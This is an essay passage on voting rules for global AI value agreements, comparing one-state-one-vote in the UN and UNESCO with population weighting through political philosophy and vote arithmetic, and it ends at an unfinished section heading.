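# State equality and population weight in global agreements on AI values

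## How governments agree on AI values and count votes

An AI value agreement is a text, legally binding or not, in which governments state values or principles that AI should respect, such as human oversight. The agreements with the widest membership come from the United Nations system, where every member state has one vote. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with about 1.46 billion, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu has roughly 146,000 times as many votes per person as India.

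Giving each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members one vote is about what one would expect if the Assembly is a meeting of states, but it seems much stranger if its texts are supposed to express what humanity wants from AI. Neither view accounts for the fact that a few countries build most advanced AI, or that some populations have more to lose from it than others. Governments have mostly been able to avoid the question because they have adopted their main AI texts without a vote.

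### The agreements so far

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced the broadest of these texts, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in November 2021. In it, member states set out "a universal framework of values, principles and actions" to guide national laws on AI. They based the framework on human dignity and human rights, and also gave prominence to gender equality and the environment. They addressed it to companies and researchers as well as governments, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". The drafters conceded in the preamble that low- and middle-income countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics.

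The General Assembly followed with two resolutions in 2024. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, of 21 March, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asks states to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. China led the drafting of resolution 78/311, of 1 July, on helping developing countries build up their own AI capacity. (The Chinese text is more about who gets to build and use AI than about how AI should behave, so it is a value agreement only at the edges.)

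In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two standing bodies through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual summary of the evidence. No more than two may share a nationality, whether they come from India, Tuvalu, the United States or China. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. Both bodies may address only non-military AI.

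Neither body has the job of legislating values, but the resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. If those understandings include principles for AI to respect, they will be an AI value agreement. The resolution contains no rule for deciding when governments have agreed.

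UN India reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced the panel's appointment at the India AI Impact Summit. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), the panel presented a preliminary report with a warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

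On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He also wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would be fast for the Assembly, which decided to set up the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024 and took eleven months just to settle their terms of reference.

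### How the General Assembly counts

Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote. "Important questions" need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Charter's list of important questions includes recommendations on international peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget, but it does not include AI. A text on the values that civilian AI should respect therefore needs only a simple majority, while a recommendation on autonomous weapons would plausibly fall under peace and security and need two thirds. The Assembly can also add categories to the two-thirds list by a simple majority, so a bare majority of states could make later AI texts harder to pass.

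Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, members "present and voting" are only those that vote yes or no, and members that abstain count as not voting. If *Y* members vote yes and *N* vote no, a proposal that needs a simple majority passes if *Y* > *N*, and one that needs two thirds passes if *Y* ≥ 2*N*.

What keeps the numbers from getting too small is the quorum: the Assembly can take a decision only when a majority of its members, at present 97 of 193, are in the room. If all 193 vote yes or no, a simple majority is 97 votes and two thirds is 129. If only 97 attend and all of them vote, 49 votes and 65 votes are enough. At the absurd limit, 97 attend, 96 abstain and a single yes carries the proposal. (After a tie the Assembly votes again within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal.)

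A realistic example is another vote from the meeting of 26 August 2025 at which the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. The United Nations summarised that meeting in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, 114 members voted yes, the United States voted no, 19 abstained and 59 did not vote. The yes side had 99% of the 115 votes that counted, but only 59% of the whole membership. The text would easily have met either of the Charter's majorities, but it would have failed a test of two thirds of all members.

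Some states that are absent from a vote may have lost the right to vote, because the rule of one state, one vote has an exception for unpaid contributions. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly when it owes at least two full years' worth of contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

The UN General Assembly could not switch to weighted voting by rewriting its own rules. A UN legal opinion traces the required majorities to Article 18 of the Charter, which the rules of procedure only repeat. Switching would require a Charter amendment ratified by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Such an amendment is very unlikely, but states could write a different counting rule into a new treaty or the rules of a new organisation.

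The Assembly mostly has the power to recommend. Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter allow it to discuss nearly anything and make recommendations to members, who may decline to follow them. Its decisions have direct effect mainly inside the organisation, where it approves the budget, admits members and sets up bodies, as Resolution 79/325 did with the panel and the Dialogue. A resolution on how AI should treat people would have no direct effect on any government or company.

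### UNESCO's rule, and adoption without a vote

UNESCO counts votes in nearly the same way. Article IV of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives each member state one vote in the General Conference, the organisation's assembly of members. A recommendation needs a simple majority of those present and voting, and an international convention, which binds the states that ratify it, needs two thirds. An older edition of the Conference's rules of procedure classes members who abstain as "non-voters", so abstentions are left out of the count, as they are in New York. The 2021 text on AI was a recommendation, so a simple majority would have been enough.

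According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation, without a counted vote. The United States was not a member at the time. It had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. Tuvalu was therefore entitled to vote, but the country with the most advanced AI industry was not, on the broadest statement of AI values that governments have made.

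Most General Assembly resolutions likewise pass by consensus, meaning the Assembly adopts a text without a vote because no state formally objects. Resolution 79/325 passed this way. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal to the world. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries. The delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that nobody should take this as a compromise on its core priorities.

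The rule for counting votes probably shapes many texts that the Assembly adopts by consensus, without a vote, although how much it does so is hard to observe. Under consensus, Tuvalu and India have the same right to object, but one state's objection cannot block a text. Any representative may ask for a recorded vote, in which the minutes list how each state voted, and the ordinary majority rule then decides. The United States asked for one on the Commonwealth of Independent States text and lost by 114 to 1. States know roughly how such a vote would go when they bargain over the wording of a consensus text.

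### What it would mean for an agreement to be legitimate

Arguments about the UN often switch between two senses of "legitimate", which the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished in a 2006 article, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. The acclamation at UNESCO is decent evidence that governments, at least, believed it had this right, but it doesn't settle whether they were correct.

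The normative sense of legitimacy is the one that matters for choosing a voting rule, but it needs some adjustment to fit AI value agreements. UNESCO attaches no penalty to ignoring its recommendation, so it hardly "rules" in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. Calling an AI value agreement legitimate makes a weaker claim, that it comes from a body or procedure with the right to set such standards and that others therefore have reason to respect them, even if they would have written them differently. This last condition separates legitimacy from simple agreement, because a government that follows a principle only because it already liked it is not treating the text as legitimate.

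The right to set rules could come from a fair procedure or from good results. Three wise experts might write a better list of AI values than 193 governments could, but most people would still doubt their standing to impose it. A fair vote could also produce a foolish or cruel list. Buchanan and Keohane combine both standards, requiring that an institution not persist in serious injustice, that it deliver benefits feasible alternatives would not, and that it keep to its own procedures and stated goals. Voting weights are part of the procedure, but they can also affect results, for instance if one rule tends to produce agreements that powerful states keep.

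One might reply that none of this matters much for texts that don't bind. A state that loses the vote can ignore the outcome, so it has little to complain about. There is something to this, and it does lower the stakes in comparison with a treaty or a tax. But non-binding texts have consequences that a losing state can't fully escape:

- UNESCO's members must submit every recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year, including recommendations they opposed, and the General Conference receives reports on what they did with it.
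- Later texts build on earlier ones. Resolution 79/325 opens by recalling six previous resolutions, and the "common understandings" of 2027 are to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.
- Governments can attach consequences afterwards. The Paris Call for AI Security is a set of principles that states and companies join by signing, and by the Bridgetown summit 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. In a video message to the summit, the French President, Emmanuel Macron, argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition for access to markets.

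UNESCO's member states described their agreement on AI values as "a globally accepted normative instrument". A government or company that cites it relies on the authority of everyone who supposedly accepted it. How much authority that is depends on whose acceptance counted and for how much.

There are four main candidates for what should give a state its say:

- Equal states: every state has the same legal standing, so every state should have the same vote.
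- Equal persons: every person counts the same, so a state's weight should grow with its population.
- Affectedness: those whose interests AI affects more should have more say over it.
- Capability: states that build AI should have extra weight, because they understand it better or because an agreement without them would achieve little.

Politicians tend to mix these arguments. In Bridgetown, Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, which is closest to an argument from equal states. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he said at the same summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, which is an argument from affectedness. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to contribute to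 "the rules that affect them", which draws on both arguments. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The first three grounds all support including every country in the discussions, since every country is a state, has people in it and is exposed to AI to some degree. Inclusion is a real gain, because by Guterres's count 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. But the three grounds imply different weights for each country's vote. Tuvalu would have 1/193 of the total vote if states count equally, and about 1/800,000 if people do.

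## Sovereign equality and the case for one state, one vote

The idea behind giving Tuvalu 1/193 of the vote is much older than the UN. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel reasoned that people are naturally equal, and that nations, which consist of people and have no common ruler, must be naturally equal too. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant," he wrote, and a small republic is as much a sovereign state as a powerful kingdom. He concluded that whatever one nation may lawfully do, any other may do as well. He wasn't proposing a way to count votes in an assembly.

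At the second Hague Peace Conference in 1907, where 44 states had one vote each, delegates fought over what equality meant for institutions. The United States, Germany and Britain wanted a standing international court on which eight great powers would always have a judge, while other states took turns. Ruy Barbosa, Brazil's delegate, objected that this ranked sovereign states by their power. Many smaller states agreed with him. The conference never settled how to choose the judges, and the court never opened.

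The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, gave each member one vote and generally required unanimity, so even a small state could block a decision. The UN Charter of 1945 kept the equal vote but mostly dropped the unanimity requirement, although the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto there. Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". One vote per state has since become the usual rule in treaties. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, found that the most significant exceptions involve regional economic integration organisations, such as the European Union.

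### Standing, votes and influence

Sovereign equality is mainly a matter of legal standing, and it doesn't by itself imply that all states should have the same vote. Tuvalu can sign treaties, own an embassy and refuse the jurisdiction of foreign courts on the same terms as India. In 1970 the General Assembly listed the elements of sovereign equality in its declaration on friendly relations between states. The list includes juridical equality, territorial integrity, and the right of each state to choose its own political and economic system, but not an equal vote.

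One state, one vote does not give states equal influence, and no other voting rule could. A country with hundreds of diplomats in New York can follow every negotiation and draft amendments, while a country with a handful has to choose which negotiations to follow. If state equality required equal influence, no international body would ever have achieved it.

The legal theorist Hans Kelsen criticised the inference from equal standing to equal votes in a 1944 article, *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization*. The Allies had just promised to found a postwar organisation on this principle, and Kelsen asked what it meant. He argued that it couldn't mean all states have the same rights and duties, because a coastal state has some that a landlocked state lacks. At most, it meant that states in the same circumstances have the same rights and duties.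 People who invoked equality usually wanted something stronger, which Kelsen identified as autonomy, meaning that no rule binds a state without its consent.

Majority voting departs from equality in this stronger sense, as autonomy, even when each state has one vote. If an assembly can make binding rules by majority, a state that votes no is bound against its will, even if its vote weighed as much as everyone else's. A defender of one state, one vote can fairly reply that the outvoted state agreed to majority voting when it joined. But if consent to the founding treaty makes equal voting compatible with sovereignty, it does the same for weighted voting. Tuvalu joined the International Monetary Fund in 2010, where votes depend mostly on financial contributions, and nobody thinks it became less sovereign by doing so.

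Tuvalu's consent to the Fund's rules seems weak, since it could only accept them or not join, and this is a reason to care about how states arrive at a voting rule. But small states didn't negotiate the General Assembly's rules on equal terms either, and most of today's members joined after others had written the Charter.

This point applies even more strongly to AI value agreements, because the existing ones aren't binding and a future treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. States keep their autonomy however the votes are counted, so anyone who thinks Tuvalu and India should have the same vote on AI values needs an argument that doesn't depend on consent.

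### The argument from equal freedom

The most promising candidate goes roughly like this:

1. States, or the peoples they stand for, are the agents that make and carry out international agreements.
2. Each of these agents has an equal claim to live free of another's rule.
3. Unequal votes put some of them under the rule of others.
4. Therefore, their votes should be equal.

States are largely the agents in AI value agreements, since governments negotiate the text, adopt it and pass whatever laws it calls for. But AI is a harder case than a border treaty. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. It adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Those powers are very uneven, though. If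 carrying out an agreement is what earns a state a say in it, governments with AI developers in their jurisdiction would seem to earn a larger say, and that would count against giving every state one vote.

The phrase "or the peoples they stand for" is also a problem, because a government may not represent its people. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, the General Assembly put off deciding who should represent the country, and the ousted government's ambassador kept the seat. It is hard to say whose equality Myanmar's vote then protected. A defender of one state, one vote can restrict the argument to governments that represent their people, but the General Assembly has no such restriction, and adding one would mean that some states judge others, which sovereign equality was supposed to prevent.

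*The Law of Peoples* (1999), by the philosopher John Rawls, is the best-known modern defence of the premise that states have an equal claim to be free. In his earlier work, Rawls had asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy in it. He then adapted the thought experiment to international relations, with choosers who represent whole peoples but don't know the size of their people's territory or population, or how strong their people is. A representative who might be speaking for either Tuvalu or India has good reason to refuse any principle that lets large peoples govern small ones. Rawls thought the representatives would agree, among other things, that peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them.

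Rawls didn't conclude from this that votes should be equal, though it seems a short step. He expected peoples to set up cooperative organisations in which each would contribute according to its size and accept returns in proportion. His peoples also differ from the UN's members. Their representatives speak for liberal societies and for what he called "decent" ones, which respect basic human rights and consult their members. Many governments with a vote in the Assembly would fail that test.

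Charles Beitz had already attacked the analogy between states and persons in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that persons have a claim to autonomy because they have consciousness, a will and ends of their own, and that states have none of these in the relevant sense. Beitz thought our objection to one state ruling another should rest on the effect on the people who live there, so a state's claim to independence depends on how justly it treats them. On this view, Vattel's comparison of small and large states to a dwarf and a giant fails, because the dwarf and the giant are one man each, whereas India has vastly more people than Tuvalu.

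Thomas Pogge pressed a related complaint against Rawls, first in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) and later in articles. He argued that if persons are what ultimately matters, persons should be the choosers in the global thought experiment, without knowing which country they will live in. A randomly chosen person is far more likely to be Indian than Tuvaluan, whereas a randomly chosen people is equally likely to be either. Rawls didn't want his choosers to reason from probabilities, but the gap shows how much depends on whether the choosers are peoples or persons. Persons who don't know their country might well prefer votes weighted by population.

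I think defenders of state equality should rely on two replies to Beitz and Pogge, neither of which treats a state as if it were a person.

Philip Pettit's reply starts from the freedom of persons. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and related work, he treats freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as exposure to a power of interference that you don't control. A slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the kindness could stop at any time. People can also be dominated through their state. If a stronger country can impose terms on your government whenever it likes, you control less through your vote at home than it seems. So equal concern for persons already gives a reason to protect each state's independence, at least where the state meets Pettit's condition of representing its people.

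Benedict Kingsbury and Jean Cohen offer a more practical defence. In *Sovereignty and Inequality* (1998), Kingsbury argued that abandoning the existing system of sovereignty would worsen inequality between countries and weaken the restraints on coercive intervention. In *Globalization and Sovereignty* (2012), Cohen defended sovereign equality as a protection for weaker political communities against powerful states that present their own projects as the will of humanity. Even if only persons ultimately matter, people in weak states have few other legal protections.

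Protection from intervention is a good reason to keep sovereignty, but it has limits as a defence of equal votes. It also protects rulers from criticism of how they treat their own people, and a ban on intervention can stay in place whatever the voting weights are. Defenders of equal votes can reply that weak states need votes to keep the ban in place, and history gives this some support. In 1960 the General Assembly adopted its declaration against colonialism by 89 votes to none, and the main colonial powers were among the nine states that abstained. But India and the Soviet Union voted for it, so it would have passed easily under population weighting too.

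The weakest premise is probably that unequal votes put some states under the rule of others. A state with 60% of the votes would rule the rest, but votes can be unequal without giving any state a majority. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have about 35%, so they would still need allies to pass anything.

Equal votes can also leave a group of states, or a great many people, repeatedly on the losing side. The Forum of Small States, an informal UN group for countries with fewer than about ten million people, has 108 members, more than half of the General Assembly. These countries rarely vote as a bloc, but one state, one vote doesn't prevent them from doing so. A defender can answer that losing to a changing majority of equals isn't the same as having a master. That seems correct, but it is an argument against fixed majorities, and it would equally support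 a weighting scheme that doesn't create one.

"Rule" is also too strong a word for non-binding texts. An outvoted state can fairly complain that others have issued a statement of AI values in the whole world's name over its objection, but that is milder than domination.

A better argument for equal votes is that they leave no formula to manipulate. Any unequal rule needs a formula, and powerful states tend to win the bargaining over it. Raymond Mikesell, a US Treasury economist, recalled in a 1994 memoir devising the original formula for quotas in the International Monetary Fund. His superior, Harry Dexter White, told him in advance roughly what quotas the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should get, and Mikesell looked for weights that would produce them. The argument is strongest against weighting votes by AI capability or by how much a state is affected, because someone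 would have to define and measure these. It is weaker against weighting by population, because governments can't easily adjust a headcount to produce a result they have already chosen.

These arguments make a strong case that every state should take part and be free to refuse, and a weaker case for equal votes as a default until states can agree on a formula that the powerful didn't write.

### Who invokes state equality for AI

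Governments have many opportunities to invoke sovereign equality. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Much of what smaller and poorer states want is a response to their earlier exclusion. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

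The clearest statement from a small state came from Barbados. AI will affect every state, Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the Assembly, and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected this and other speeches from the debate, and they show how differently governments use the language of sovereignty:

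- South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals. That is partly a claim from contribution.
- Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
- India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the right of each nation to shape its own AI ecosystem according to its own goals. This is a claim to be left alone, and India would gain far more than any small state from votes that follow population.

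None of these is a demand for equal votes. Mottley's "opportunity to shape" is compatible with several voting rules, as long as small states have a real chance to affect the text.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, comes closer in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It told the Geneva meeting that talks on AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South can participate substantively and has "an equal voice". This could mean an equal voice for each country or for the South as a whole alongside the North, and the two would produce quite different assemblies.

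The Group of 77 has an interest in keeping one state, one vote. More than 130 UN members belong to it, which is enough for a two-thirds majority, so if they vote together they can adopt any AI text under the present rules. They also contain most of the world's people, so the group might keep its majority under population weighting, but power within it would shift from its many small members to a few large ones.

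The United States emphasizes another aspect of sovereignty, the freedom not to be bound. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government that takes this view has little reason to care how votes are weighted, since it doesn't intend to treat the result as binding.

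### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made equality between states a theme of its AI diplomacy. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping made sovereign equality the first principle of a broader Global Governance Initiative, under which all countries should be "equal participants, decision-makers and beneficiaries". The term "decision-makers" is about the closest these texts come to addressing voting.

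The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is supposed to put this into practice. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. Eight more states, including Brunei and Dominica, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Dominica has fewer than 100,000 people. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members.

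According to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These values are very general, but they make it at least a minimal agreement on AI values. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, report that members will uphold sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, and that joining won't unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development.

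It is less clear how WAICO will count votes. Sun and Zhou list decision procedures among the agreement's contents but don't describe them. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The commitment to sovereign equality makes one vote per state, or consensus, the most likely rule, but Kelsen's argument and China's own practice show that it doesn't guarantee either. China has about 26% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded a decade earlier. Major decisions there need three quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone.

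### Why a state of 1.4 billion defends equal votes

China has about 17% of the world's people but 0.5% of the votes in the General Assembly. Weighting votes by population would multiply its share by more than thirty and give it about four times the weight of the United States.

China's stated reason is fairness to developing countries. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, complains that these countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance while the technology advances quickly. The complaint is accurate and China may well mean it, but several other explanations also fit the facts.

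The most straightforward explanation for China's support of one state, one vote is that many friendly states vote in the General Assembly. The People's Republic won its UN seat in 1971 by 76 votes to 35, and African states cast about a third of the votes in favor. China usually works alongside the Group of 77. A coalition of a hundred small and middle-sized states gives it more influence in the Assembly than 17% of a population-weighted vote would, and population weighting would also give India slightly more votes than China.

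China can also exert influence without relying on its vote. It hosts WAICO, and Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The largest member of an organisation loses less influence under equal voting when the other members rely on it for training and technology.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on the organisation's proposed design, contrasts WAICO with the AI principles of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, which tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. WAICO requires only that its members be sovereign. The equality of states that China wants mainly protects a government from having others judge its political system. Population weighting offers no such protection, because it rests on the equal claims of persons, and anyone who accepts those claims will soon ask whether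 those persons chose the government that casts their votes. As a one-party state, China has good reason to avoid that question, even if doing so leaves it with a much smaller share of the vote.

These motives don't count against equal votes themselves, since Barbados also has an interest in equal votes. But they do make support from a very large state weaker evidence that the rule is fair. China gives up votes it would have under another rule, but it keeps its allies, its other sources of influence and its protection from scrutiny.

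## Equal persons and the case for population weighting

The main complaint against equal votes for states is that a vote shared by more than a billion people gives each of them far less influence than one shared by a few thousand. China's government may be content with one vote in 193, but nobody has asked the 1.4 billion people who share that vote whether they are.

Worldometer's *Population by country*, a list based on UN estimates, gives India 1,476,625,576 people in 2026 and Tuvalu 9,362. With one vote per state, Tuvalu has about 158,000 times as many votes per person as India, somewhat more than a calculation from rounded populations would give. The ratio was about 154,000 to 1 a year earlier, and it will keep rising as long as India's population grows and Tuvalu's shrinks.

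Tuvalu and India are an extreme pair, so looking at what groups of states could do together is more informative. This table uses the same population figures and assumes that all 193 members vote yes or no.

| UN members | What they could do with one vote each | People | Share of all members' people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 smallest | Block a text that needs two thirds | 78 million | 0.9% |
| 97 smallest | Pass a text by simple majority | 285 million | 3.5% |
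| 129 smallest | Pass a text that needs two thirds | 727 million | 8.8% |
| India and China | Cast two votes | 2.89 billion | 35% |
| 7 largest | Cast seven votes | 4.24 billion | 51% |

Under the Assembly's rules, governments of 3.5% of the people could adopt a statement of AI values against the governments of the other 96.5%. This is very unlikely, since small states rarely vote as a bloc, but it shows how little popular support the rules require.

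### The argument from equal persons

The argument for population weighting starts from the equality of persons and ends with the weight of states:

1. Persons, rather than states, are the final units of moral concern.
2. Equal concern for persons in a common decision requires giving each of them an equal say.
3. A government's vote stands for its people.
4. Therefore, a state's voting weight should be proportional to its population.

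The philosopher Peter Singer represents the first premise. In *One World*, Singer (2002) argued that concern for justice shouldn't stop at national borders, and criticised Rawls for limiting his theory of justice to what members of one society owe each other. His main example was the atmosphere. He argued that no one has a greater claim than anyone else to its limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, so a fair starting point is an equal share for each person. By his figures, the United States was then using five times its share and India about a third of its own.

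A say in AI values is harder to divide among countries than emissions rights. A country can use its emissions quota whatever other countries do, but with a tiny share of the votes it needs allies to affect the outcome. Still, the moral premise seems solid, and people on both sides of the debate over state equality accept it. Pettit's defence of independent states, for example, rests on the freedom of the persons who live in them.

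In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the political theorist David Held supported something close to the second premise. He argued that people should have equal rights in shaping the political framework that creates and limits their opportunities. He thought democracy had to extend across borders because much of that framework now does.

Charles Beitz attacked the analogy between states and persons, but in *Political Equality* (1989) he denied that fairness simply means equal power over outcomes. He asked instead whether every participant could reasonably accept the terms of participation, and one of the interests he counted was public recognition as an equal. On this view, unequal votes per person aren't automatically unfair, but they need a good justification, and a ratio of 158,000 to 1 would need a very good one.

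The third premise has the least support from philosophers who accept the other two. Daniele Archibugi, who developed the idea of cosmopolitan democracy with Held, argued in *The Global Commonwealth of Citizens* (2008) that citizens need representation in world affairs separate from their governments. Singer (2001) complained in *Dream of a world where people come before power* that the General Assembly ignores how many more people India represents than Iceland, but his suggested model for a more democratic UN was the directly elected European Parliament. For these writers, weighting governments' votes by population would be at best a substitute for giving people votes.

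### Does equal concern require an equal say?

Decision-makers can show people equal concern without giving them equal votes, as parents do with their children and good judges do with litigants. A small committee could likewise write a list of AI values that protected everyone, Tuvaluans as carefully as Indians, from fraud, surveillance and arbitrary decisions by machines. If equal concern only requires protecting each person's basic interests, the second premise is false, and population weighting loses its main support.

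The difficulty is deciding which interests are basic. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argued that people disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to read their own interests into their judgements. If only some people decide, the others have reason to doubt that their interests counted equally. An equal say lets people see that they are being treated as equals, even when they are outvoted.

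This reply is especially strong for AI value agreements. Governments disagree about whether such texts should centre on human rights and democracy, as the OECD's principles do, or on development and each country's freedom to choose its own path. A committee that protected basic interests would have to take a side in that disagreement before it began. People can agree in advance that a text shouldn't permit killing them, but most of the text would remain undecided.

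However, an equal say may be fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. The textbook case study *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019) makes this point about a global assembly of people's representatives. World trade accounts for 10–15% of some countries' economies and 60–70% of others'. Giving two people the same say over issues that matter much more to one of them fails to treat them as equals. The second premise is therefore safest for values that concern nearly everyone to a similar degree, such as whether an AI system should admit that it isn't human, and weaker for issues that mainly affect a few populations.

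### Whose votes a government casts

Even if every person should have an equal say, population weighting gives that say to their government, which is a serious problem when the people never chose it. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that grades political systems, estimated in its 2025 report that 72% of the world's people live under autocratic rule. In a vote on a text about AI surveillance, a government that uses the technology against its critics would cast those critics' share of the vote, and a larger population would give it more influence.

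The headcount also includes people the government doesn't claim to represent. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the 11.6 million residents of the United Arab Emirates. Weighting by residents would count these foreigners towards the Emirati government's weight, although few could ever become citizens. Weighting by citizens would avoid this, but many migrants would then count only towards the weight of the country they had left.

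Singer proposed that a tribunal of judges and election experts should regularly examine each government, and that the UN should refuse to recognise those that couldn't show they had their people's support. This would keep the third premise true, but it would leave most of humanity without a say, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that starts from the equality of persons. Much would depend on how the tribunal judged India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, a label the Indian government rejects. Indians account for almost 18 points of that 72%.

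Elected governments raise a different problem, because each casts its country's whole population weight as a block. Suppose the government of a country of 1.4 billion people backs an AI text that 51% of them support and 49% oppose. Even without error or fraud, the count would record all 1.4 billion as in favour, including the 686 million who are against it.

The Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* makes a similar complaint about the existing system: parties outside a national government have no influence in the Assembly. Both problems also exist under one state, one vote. The Emirati government already votes on behalf of its foreign residents, and India's government ignores its opposition when it votes in the Assembly.

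The problem of block votes is fairly clearly worse under equal state votes than under population weighting. Suppose each government votes as a bare majority of its people wants. Under population weighting, a text needs the governments of half the world's people, and half the people in each of those countries, so the support of just over a quarter of humanity is enough. That is far from a majority, but with equal votes, bare majorities in the 97 smallest states are enough, which is about 143 million people, or 1.7% of humanity.

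Autocracies would have more votes under population weighting than under an equal rule. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies among 179 countries, so they would have roughly half the votes under an equal rule and 72% under population weighting. Most of the gap comes from India. Counting India as a democracy lowers the autocracies' share by population to about 54%, close to their share under an equal rule.

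The reply that one state, one vote has the same faults is correct, but it shows only that population weighting isn't uniquely bad. The third premise still fails, because a person whose government votes against their wishes hasn't had an equal say under either rule.

States could reduce the problem by dividing their votes. The Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* argues that a single vote cannot express the diversity of views inside a country, and gives the example of Brazil with a dozen votes. Its delegation could cast seven for a text and five against. But governments have little reason to give votes to their opponents. Nearly all American states award their whole block of presidential electors to the statewide winner, because dividing it would reduce the state's influence. The square-root rule is a different remedy,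 which lets states vote as blocks but compensates by giving large ones less weight than they would have if votes were proportional to population.

### Domination by numbers

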